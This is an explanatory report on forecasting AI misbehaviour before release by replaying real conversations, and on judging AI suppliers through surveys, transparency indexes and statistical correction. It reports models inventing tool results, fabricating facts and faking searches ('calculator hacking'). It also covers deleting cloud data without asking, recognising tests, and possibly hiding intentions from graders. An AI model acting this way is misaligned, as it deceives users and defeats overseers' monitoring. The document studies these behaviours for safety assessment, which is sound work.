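5. After release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies with the same instructions, and compare the two rates.

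Suppose a customer asked the bank's old agent about a fee, got an answer, and then asked it to raise her transfer limit. The new agent receives all of that, including the old agent's answer, and replies to her last request. The replay stops there because nobody knows what she would have written next. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and saw no meaningful improvement.

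The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The sample left out business accounts, software that calls the models directly, and conversations with attached files. A language model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

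### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues made 60 forecasts, one for each kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast off by that much would be either 15 or about 6.7.

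A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are always common and others always rare. For GPT-5.4 alone, the simulation has a correlation of about 0.88, calculated from the published rates. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gives about 0.87.

Predicting whether a fault will become more or less common is a harder test. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of past conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across the nine, there were 13 cases in which the real rate of one kind changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those changes (92%), and the challenging prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

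Three of the challenging prompts' six wrong predictions concern extremism. No model gave an unsafe reply to any of the extremism prompts, so they predicted no change. The simulation was right all three times, but the changes it predicted were smaller than one case per 100,000 replies. Without extremism, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the challenging prompts 7 times. When small changes are also included, the simulation was right 20 times out of 27 and the challenging prompts 16 times.

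### What they got wrong

The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
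| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast rate was 21 times too low and implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate, when the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

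Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming nothing would change. It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. Williams and colleagues point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on only 3 of the 9 others. That comparison favours the simulation, because "no change" is bound to be wrong about behaviours selected for having changed the most. Before release, an assessor doesn't know which behaviours those are. But an assessor who assumes no change will never be warned of a problem with a new model.

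Nine of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of more than 1.5, and all nine were too low, so an assessor who relied on them would have expected a safer model than the one users got.

### When the forecasts were made

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. They did this the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results, but too late to inform the decision to release the model.

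After seeing the results, the researchers found two mistakes of their own. One made the estimates from the challenging prompts less accurate than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse. Correcting each mistake made the simulation look less impressive. The June version of the paper by Williams and colleagues reports how many behaviours the simulation scored better on at each stage.

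| Forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 7 of 9 |
| 20 April, after release but blind | 12 of 20 | 8 of 9 |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

The simulation's advantage over "no change" was never statistically significant. Its advantage over the challenging prompts was clear in the blind forecasts (p = 0.006) but marginal after the corrections (p = 0.047), and the researchers do not treat the corrected result as confirmation. Only the forecasts of 6 March were made under the conditions an assessor would face, and they did not significantly beat either alternative.

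### Finding a new kind of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT over the whole period. They later ran their audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1 and it detected the behaviour, so OpenAI could have known about it in advance.

For GPT-5.4, researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misaligned behaviour. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. This assumes that the audit catches every such behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. The evidence for that assumption is one fairly common behaviour that was found in hindsight.

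### Where the errors come from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because users write different things to the new model. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations after its release. If r(5.4→5.2) is its rate of a behaviour in GPT-5.2's old conversations, r(5.4→5.4) its rate in a replay of its own, and r(5.4) its real rate, then

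r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)]

The first bracket is the error from the environment, since it compares the same conversations in different environments. The second is the error from the prompts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the real rate is 20, the replay of the model's own conversations gives 10, and the replay of the older ones gives 15. The simulated environment halves the rate, the older prompts raise it by half, and the forecast is 25% too low. The errors partly cancel, so a forecast can be more accurate than the simulation it relies on.

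The largest errors for GPT-5.4, including the one for calculator hacking, came mostly from the replay environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from the real product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

They suggest using only the most recent conversations to reduce the error from prompts. For the typical behaviour, rates varied more from week to week with the same model than between successive models. However, OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so users' messages may not explain all of the variation.

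A developer can measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model's own conversations. OpenAI's safety report *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes such a check on GPT-5.5. The typical error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, where several errors were too large to be due to chance.

OpenAI then compared the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that series, with the simulation of GPT-5.5, so that any distortion common to both would cancel. It forecast a rise in disallowed sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and a fall in harmful replies about mental health from 0.03% to 0.02%. An assessor could estimate the new model's real rate by multiplying the old model's real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. If the bank's old agent fails 0.8% of real requests, and the simulated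 rates are 0.4% for the old agent and 0.5% for the new one, the estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 1%. But the simulation may distort the two models' rates differently. With the published figures for GPT-5.4, this adjustment would have improved the forecasts for harassment and hate and worsened those for sexual content and non-violent wrongdoing.

Improving the simulation also makes old forecasts harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) included forecasts and called the method "still experimental". By July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with GPT-5.5's real rates. It promised to prioritise such comparisons in future.

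### Whether the model can tell

Evaluation awareness, a system's recognition that it is being tested, can make a dangerous model look safe. Real users' messages should contain fewer clues to a test than invented ones. To check, Williams and colleagues had separate copies of GPT-5.2 look for signs of awareness in GPT-5.2's real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests.

| Sign of awareness | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
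|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, classes the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The conventional tests were easy to spot from their format, such as exam-style questions. Awareness of being tested was slightly lower in replayed conversations than in real ones on all three measures. A comment on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this is because tool errors and other surprises make a model suspect a test, and a replay may contain fewer of them.

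### Simulating the tools

Tools make replay harder for agents than for chatbots. When the assessor replays an old request to move money, the bank's new agent can't be given access to real accounts, because it might cause the harm that the assessor wants to predict. Recreating every account as it stood on the day of the request may be impossible.

OpenAI's solution is a tool simulator, a language model that predicts what each tool would have returned. Williams and colleagues tested it on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and GPT-5.5 replayed the last turn. The simulator had four aids:

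- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result when the new model made the same request
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
- a database of past tool requests and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. With a perfect simulator, the rate would be 50%.

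The researchers got that result after eight rounds of improving the simulator against this judge, while also improving the judge. When OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.6 Sol, with that model as the judge, the model chose the simulated ending 42% of the time.

Realistic endings also don't guarantee accurate rates of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead a model to misbehave, so an agent would look safer than it is if simulated tools failed less often than real ones. The evidence on rates is encouraging but limited. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own tasks, OpenAI described its rates of misbehaviour as "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

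The simulation also forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw a similar increase when its employees used the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the next model, Astra, received about 53% fewer flags for such actions than GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation on more than 54,000 Codex tasks.

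### Replays by outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a developer's conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older models from 2023 and 2024. Users had agreed to share these chats in return for free access. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using OpenAI's recent data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

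The graders used the model's private reasoning to identify deception, but auditors usually can't see that either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found in a related analysis with more models that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

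Public chats are much less useful for estimating how agents will behave. Sheahan and Carroll identified six behaviours most relevant to agents, including lying about tools, and the estimation errors for these were about 37 times larger than for other behaviours. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% are only a greeting.

They also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four developers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Petri, Anthropic's tool for auditing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, ranked 11 of these models in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). Ordinary chats may therefore provide some evidence about serious misbehaviour. But Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly depend on common faults, and they don't know which explanation is right. The judge might also favour OpenAI's models.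 Replacing it with o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

In this work, nobody has published a check of WildChat forecasts against another developer's real traffic, so an auditor who uses these forecasts on another company's model doesn't know whether the errors would be similar.

### What a replay misses

The method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. If a failure has probability p in each reply, the chance of seeing it at least once in n replies is

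1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A sample of 200,000 replies has a 63% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 200,000 replies. A million replayed conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend keeping adversarial tests and developing separate methods for rare failures.

The forecasts also assume that people will use the new model as they used the old one. A much more capable model, or one with new tools, may get requests that don't appear in any earlier conversation. Finally, the fixed grading instructions may miss a fault both before and after release. The forecast can then match the rate measured after release even though both are too low. This could happen if future models learn to hide their intentions in the reasoning that graders read.

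Replaying old conversations would save the bank's assessor from writing scenarios, but the assessor would still have to run the agent. A set of 300 replays would leave as much sampling uncertainty as 300 ordinary runs, and the simulation would add its own error. If that error were a factor of 1.5, an agent that will fail 1.4% of real requests could fail only 0.93% in the replay. The largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates like this, so the assessor should not approve an agent whose replayed failure rate is only just below 1%.

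## Answering on behalf of an organisation

The bank's assessor also has to judge the company that supplies the agent. She needs to know whether it tests a new version before its own staff start using it, who can stop a release, and what it would do if the agent began emptying accounts. She can't find this out by replaying conversations, because these questions concern people and procedures. She can send the supplier a questionnaire, but if it doesn't reply, she has to work out the answers from what it has published.

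The supplier's own reply would count as a measured answer and her reconstruction as a predicted one, but the label "measured" makes the reply sound more reliable than it is. When she runs the agent on a scenario, she sees how it behaves, whereas a company filling in a form only describes its own behaviour, and that description may be mistaken or too favourable.

### Policy, answer and conduct

Suppose a supplier promises in its incident plan to switch off a faulty agent within an hour. If a buyer asked, the supplier's staff would say half an hour, but in the last real incident they took nine hours. The buyer needs to decide whether she wants to know what the policy is, what the organisation would answer, or what it would do. A published plan is enough to establish the policy. It is also a fair guide to the answer, since whoever answers will probably look it up, but it is much weaker evidence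 of what the organisation would do in an emergency.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which the non-profit Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies, contains several examples of the difference between a company's stated policies and its conduct. It describes the quality scores for Meta's whistleblowing policy as reasonable, but adds that Meta undermined the policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. In its answer about emergencies, OpenAI said that it had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o too flattering. That is better evidence of conduct than any plan, although it concerns one kind of incident.

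Google DeepMind's reply to the institute's survey shows how a company's answer can differ from its documents. The survey asked whether each company had released the same version of its latest flagship model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had changed the model further and documented all the changes. In a comment, it added that the summary for Gemini 3.1 Pro did not mention some very minor changes, and that it regarded the earlier 3.0 Pro as its last new flagship. An assessor with only the 3.1 Pro summary would have had no reason to suspect any change.

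An organisation's policies can also change. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger limits. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) also reports this retreat. An assessor who answers from a policy should therefore record its version and date.

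### Filling in the answers from public documents

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, has done this work on a large scale. It gives AI developers a point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, such as the data they trained on or who can review a model before release. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, six of which had not supplied a report. For those six, the work went as follows:

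1. The researchers wrote down what would earn each point, with an example of a good disclosure.
2. They searched the company's own websites, code repositories, papers and reports to regulators. They left out press coverage, which the company might not have confirmed.
3. Two researchers scored each item separately and then settled their differences.
4. They sent the company the draft and invited corrections.

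The last two steps show how much can go wrong. Across all 13 companies, the two scorers disagreed on 10.6% of items despite reading the same evidence. The companies then clarified or corrected an average of 18.9 of their 100 answers, which raised the average score by 9.7 points. These figures include companies that had written their own reports.

The team also had an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 do the search. For each item, the agent could search the company's sites up to ten times and read any PDF it found. It returned a score of 0 or 1, its confidence, the evidence with links, a list of what was missing and its reasons. The team then compared the agent's findings with their own. The table gives the average number of items per company.

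| Subject | Agent missed something people found | Agent found something people missed |
|---|---|---|
| Data, computing and other inputs | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| The model and its release | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Use, monitoring and policies | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| All | 8 | 13 |

The agent did best where the facts were scattered over many pages, and worst where the task required close reading of a few long documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, so experts had to check everything it found. Claude 4 is a 2025 model, and a current one may do better. But such errors matter more in a safety assessment than in a search for disclosures. If a company writes that it plans to test models before internal use, an agent may record that it already does.

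An assessor who copied this design would also have to change the scoring. The agent gave 1 if the evidence clearly met every criterion and 0 otherwise, so a company that published nothing got the same score as one that published an unfavourable fact in too little detail. That is right for a transparency index, because the researchers want to measure failure to disclose. But a form that asks whether a supplier tests its agent needs a third option, "unknown".

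### What companies added when somebody asked

Between editions, the transparency index changed how it gathered information, which makes it something close to an experiment.

| Edition | Who gathered the information | Companies scored | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Researchers | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | Companies | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | Companies for seven, researchers for six | 13 | 41 |

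The first two editions give the cleanest comparison because they used the same 100 items. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researchers used public information and let companies dispute the scores. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), they asked 19 developers for reports and got 14. On average, each company disclosed something new on 16.6 items. If each of those items earned a point, the average score without these disclosures would have been about 41, not far above the previous year's 37. Most of the rise therefore seems to have come from asking the companies, and an assessor with only the public documents would have missed more than a quarter of the answers.

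Some of the new answers were simple. Several companies said they had used no human labour to create training data. Until they said so, outsiders could not have known whether they had used none or were refusing to discuss the subject.

The set of companies also changed, and those scored in 2023 had seven months to improve after seeing the questions and their own marks. Still, all six companies that appear in every edition scored higher in 2024.

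The fall in 2025 is weak evidence about the effect of asking, because the researchers kept only nine items unchanged, made several others stricter and scored some companies for the first time. Comparing companies within that edition is more useful. Based on the published scores, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and the other six averaged 25. IBM's 95 accounts for some of the gap, but without it the reporting companies still averaged 47.

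Companies that decline to report may simply be more secretive. Wan and colleagues checked this using six items that anyone can see if they exist, such as published model weights or terms of use. The reporting companies scored 4.6 out of 6 on these items and the others scored 3.5, about a quarter less. If secrecy had lowered the whole score by the same proportion, the companies without reports would have averaged about 41. The remaining 16 points of the gap would then be information that the researchers couldn't find and the companies might have supplied. This is close to the 16.6 items from 2024, but the match may be luck because the check used only six items and 13 companies.

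### Who answered the safety survey

The AI Safety Index covers more of the bank assessor's questions. For the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute emailed a survey to nine companies. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies, including xAI, had answered for the previous edition.

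Each of the five companies that answered got a higher overall score than any of the four that didn't. On a scale where an A+ is 4.3, the companies that answered averaged 1.83 and the rest averaged 0.58. But Z.ai, which answered, scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba, which didn't, and both got a D-.

The institute had no rule that counted a missing answer as a "no". Reviewers received the public evidence and any survey answers, and they graded six areas using their own weights. Answering the survey was one of ten indicators in the information-sharing area. If a reviewer weighted those ten equally, not answering could directly lower the overall grade by at most about 0.07 points. The rest of the 1.25-point gap must come from what the reviewers did or did not learn about the companies.

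The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it can't verify what companies tell it. In some places, the index treats a lack of evidence almost as a "no". For example, it criticises xAI because there is "no evidence of a meaningful safety team". xAI's grade fell from D to F in the edition for which it stopped answering, but the index doesn't show how much of the fall was due to the company's silence.

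In the survey, Z.ai reported all five emergency measures on the list: a tested way to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a tested way to restrict what a model can do, a live drill in the past year, a written plan with a named commander, and 24-hour contacts in government. An assessor working from documents would probably have guessed that Z.ai was badly prepared, because it has no published safety framework. Its survey answers may be too generous, but reviewers could consider them. They had no such answers from Alibaba, which has no published framework either and didn't reply.

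The reviewers' comments on who can stop a release raised two problems that an assessor would have missed by asking only "Do you have a safety committee?" They want OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and they couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

### Asking one insider

If the company won't answer officially, somebody who works there might. Researchers who study organisations often rely on such a person, called a key informant, who is usually a senior manager. *An empirical assessment of key informant approaches in quantitative organizational research* warns that single informants have limited reliability, especially on complex matters.

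People in the same organisation can disagree a great deal. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* combined 115 samples with 37,752 people and found a correlation of only 0.22 between employees' ratings of their own work and their supervisors' ratings of it, so one rating accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A statistical correction raised the correlation only to 0.34. However, these ratings are opinions about individuals, and both employees and supervisors have an interest in the result. Two engineers would probably agree more often on whether a drill took place in May, but they might disagree just as much on whether management takes safety seriously. The Iowa spouses similarly agreed about operations but disagreed about each other's memory.

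Asking several people helps, particularly if the assessor doesn't treat them all alike. Van Bruggen, Lilien and Kacker, in *Informants in organizational marketing research*, found that when informants disagree, weighting their answers by confidence or competence gives better estimates than a simple average. Suppose an engineer on call thinks that switching off the agent everywhere would take 2 hours and is 80% confident, while a sales manager says 10 hours and is 20% confident. The simple average is 6 hours, and the weighted one is

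(0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 3.6 hours

Weighting the two people's answers can't correct an error they share, for instance because both read the same outdated plan. If the company has ever had to switch the agent off, the log from that day is better evidence than either person's opinion.

### Simulating the organisation's decisions

An assessor could also use language models to simulate the supplier's chief executive, head of safety and head of sales debating whether to withdraw a profitable but faulty agent. Researchers have tried simulating the committee that sets US interest rates this way, and its real decisions are public.

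Hou, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FedSight AI*, gave each simulated member economic figures and the Beige Book, the central bank's report on regional business conditions. The members debated the options and voted. The best version was right for 93.75% of the meetings in 2023 and 2024, or 15 of the 16 scheduled meetings. The real committee left rates unchanged at nine of the 16, so always predicting "no change" would have been right 56% of the time. But the meetings were over before the paper appeared, so the results could have been in the language model's training data.

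*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs* (2025) simulated the same committee with much less success, reaching an F1 score of 0.48 across 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025. F1 combines the share of predicted decisions that were right with the share of real decisions the simulation caught, and a perfect score is 1. Without debate, the simulated members leaned strongly towards leaving rates unchanged, and debate reduced this tendency. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the periods and measures differ, but together they give little reason to expect 94% in general.

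A rate-setting committee is also unusually easy to simulate, because it answers nearly the same question eight times a year from published data and then explains its decision. The bank's supplier may never have had to choose between its revenue and a recall. A simulation of that choice would mostly reflect the language model's training data about companies in general, and nobody could check it until an emergency forced the supplier to choose.

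### Why silence is informative

Companies have many reasons not to reply. Of those that declined to take part in the 2025 transparency index, one said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. But a company with something to hide has an extra reason, so the answers are probably not missing at random.

Suppose 100 suppliers are asked "Do you test new versions before your staff use them?" and everyone who replies answers truthfully. The figures are invented.

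| | Reply | Stay silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test first | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Don't test first | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Before hearing from a supplier, the assessor should put the chance that it tests at 60%. If it stays silent, the chance falls to 12 in 40, or 30%. She will conclude that 48% of suppliers test if she counts silence as "no", and that 80% do if she assumes the silent ones resemble those that replied. Giving each silent supplier a 30% chance produces the right total, 48 + 0.3 × 40 = 60, but she can calculate the 30% only if she knows something about the silent suppliers.

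She also has to predict what the supplier does, and a language model that learned from other companies' survey replies would predict what the supplier would say. If nearly every company says that it tests first, the model will predict that answer even for suppliers that don't test first.

### What each scoring rule rewards

An estimate that is accurate on average can still be a bad way to score companies that know the rule. Suppose the assessor publishes scores that give a company 1 point for testing first and 0 for not testing.

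| Supplier | Silence counts as "no" | Silence earns the predicted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and replies | 1 | 1 |
| Tests and stays silent | 0 | 0.3 |
| Doesn't test and admits it | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't test and stays silent | 0 | 0.3 |

If the assessor counts silence as "no", a supplier that tests has the most to gain from replying, and one that doesn't test gains nothing by staying silent. If the assessor uses a predicted score instead, a supplier that doesn't test does better by staying silent than by telling the truth, and it gains more when more of the other silent suppliers test. This advantage would disappear if every supplier that tests replied, because the assessor could then infer that the silent ones don't test. But some suppliers that test may not reply because they are busy or fear lawsuits.

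The transparency index gives companies no points for information they don't disclose, and in 2024 they responded by disclosing a large amount of new information. But only seven companies sent reports in 2025, half as many as the year before. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five large US developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

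Counting silence as "no" also rewards a false "yes", since an honest "no" scores no better than silence. An honest answer can also attract criticism that silence avoids. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after the model was in broad use inside the company. The institute's index recommended that OpenAI evaluate such risks before broad internal use, but its main recommendations to the four silent companies didn't mention the subject. OpenAI's candour doesn't seem to have hurt it much, since it still came first in risk assessment.

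The bank has more power over its supplier than the institute has over AI companies, because it can refuse to buy. It can make replying a condition of the contract and ask for proof with each "yes", such as the report of the last drill or the log of a withdrawn version. When deciding whether to buy, the bank should count a missing reply as a failure. Its records should still keep "no reply" separate from "no", or somebody will later mistake the missing reply for a fact about how the supplier works.

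## Correcting predictions with a small sample of real tests

The bank's assessor can check any prediction about the agent by running the scenario, whereas she can rarely check what a supplier would do in an emergency. If she chooses the scenarios at random, she can also use the results to correct the predictions for those she didn't run. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its current name, which statisticians shorten to PPI.

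### How the correction works

Suppose the bank now pays for 500 runs instead of 300.

1. The assessor chooses a predictor and has it mark each of the 10,000 scenarios as a pass or a failure. It predicts 300 failures, or 3%.
2. She draws 500 scenarios at random as her audit sample and runs the agent on them.
3. She compares the two sets of answers on the audit sample. The predictor expected 16 failures (3.2%) and the agent failed 25 times (5%), so the predictions were 1.8 points too low.
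4. She adds this difference to the average prediction for all 10,000 scenarios, which gives 3% + 1.8% = 4.8%.

If f is the predicted answer and y the measured one, with 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the formula is

estimate = (1/N) Σ fᵢ + (1/n) Σ (yⱼ − fⱼ)

The first sum covers all N scenarios and the second covers the n audited ones. The result is slightly below the measured 5% because the predicted failure rate was 3.2% in the audit sample and 3% across all scenarios, so the sample was probably a little harder than average.

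The method works even with a poor predictor. Over many random audit samples, the average prediction in the sample equals the average prediction for all 10,000 scenarios, so the two cancel and leave the true failure rate. If that rate is 5%, a useless predictor that always predicts a pass still gives, on average, 0% + (5% − 0%) = 5%, and one that always predicts a failure gives 100% + (5% − 100%) = 5%. This is also why, when Zhang and colleagues predicted the scores of stronger models, the only method that beat a random sample was an estimator of this type.

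The correction applies only to the average. It adds 180 failures to the 300 predicted, but the engineer still doesn't know which scenarios produce the additional failures.

### Attaching an interval

The width of the interval depends on how often the predictor was wrong about individual scenarios. Suppose the audit came out like this:

| | Agent failed | Agent passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted failure | 14 | 2 | 16 |
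| Predicted pass | 11 | 473 | 484 |
| Total | 25 | 475 | 500 |

The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(Var(y − f)/n + Var(f)/N)

The variance is 0.0257 for the differences between measured and predicted answers, and 0.0291 for the predictions. This gives a margin of 1.4 points and an interval from 3.4% to 6.2%. The 500 real runs alone would give 5% plus or minus 1.9 points. Both intervals are far above the bank's 1% limit, so the assessor could have rejected this agent without any predictions.

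This textbook interval can be unreliable for rates near zero. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) calculate the interval for the logarithm of the odds and convert it back to a rate, so it can't fall below zero. Here their method gives 3.5% to 6.5%. An audit sample with no failures needs different methods.

### What the predictions save

A bad predictor can make the interval wider. If the predictor had flagged 3.2% of scenarios at random, the margin would be 2.5 points, compared with 1.9 for the real runs alone. The remedy is to give the predictions a weight, λ:

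estimate = average y in the audit + λ × (average f overall − average f in the audit)

With λ = 1 this is the original formula, and with λ = 0 it ignores the predictions. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes, any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so the assessor can choose the one that gives the narrowest interval. When predictions greatly outnumber real tests, nearly all the uncertainty comes from

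Var(y − λf) = Var(y) − 2λ Cov(y, f) + λ² Var(f)

If y is the measured answer on a scenario and f is the predicted one, the variance of y − λf is smallest when λ = Cov(y, f)/Var(f). It then equals (1 − ρ²) Var(y), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and measured answers on individual scenarios. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of runs, the correction reaches the same precision as real tests alone while saving a fraction ρ² of them.

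| Correlation | Real tests saved | Runs needed to match 500 without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 455 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 375 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 255 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 95 |

In the bank's audit, the correlation is 0.69 and the best weight is about 0.8. With that weight, the 500 runs give an estimate as precise as about 910 runs would without predictions. Simulated survey respondents helped much less in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*. They improved precision by no more than a 14% larger human sample would have, which corresponds to a correlation of at most 0.35.

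### The older method behind it

Survey statisticians have long known the unweighted formula as the difference estimator, as Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. It is also a special case of augmented inverse propensity weighting, which James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and others developed in the 1990s for missing data. In that method, each item can have its own chance πᵢ of a real test:

estimate = (1/N) Σ [fᵢ + (Rᵢ/πᵢ)(yᵢ − fᵢ)]

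Rᵢ is 1 if the assessor ran scenario i and 0 if she didn't. Suppose each short scenario has a 2% chance of being run and each long one has a 10% chance. Each short scenario she runs then represents 50 short ones, so the predictor's error on it counts 50 times, while an error on a long one counts 10 times. Dividing each error by the scenario's chance of being run is the "inverse propensity weighting", and the predictions "augment" it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula reduces to PPI if every scenario has the same chance, n/N.

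The general method is "doubly robust", which means that in large samples it gives the right average if either the predictions or the estimated chances of each scenario being tested are right. An assessor who has a computer draw the audit sample knows these chances exactly, so she doesn't need to trust the predictor. If she inherits somebody else's test results, she has to estimate how likely each scenario was to be tested. If those estimates are wrong, she may have to rely on the predictor.

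### Why a judge may save at most half

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how much human labeling evaluators can save by having a language model judge answers and correcting its verdicts with a few human labels. It proves that no unbiased method beats the weighted correction when results are pass-or-fail and the answers that humans label are chosen at random. A judge can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the human labels, however many verdicts it gives.

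Their main theorem concerns judges that are no more accurate than the model they evaluate. If the judge is right on at least half of the items, but on no larger a share than the model passes, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most halve the number of human labels needed. The reasoning, with b for the model's pass rate, is roughly as follows:

1. Replace each verdict with the true chance of a pass given that verdict. In the bank's audit, a predicted failure would become 12.5% (2 of 16) and a predicted pass 97.7% (473 of 484). This never lowers the correlation.
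2. Count a probability c as missing by 1 − c when the model passes and by c when it fails. A judge that is wrong on at least a share 1 − b of items still misses by at least 1 − b on average after the replacement.
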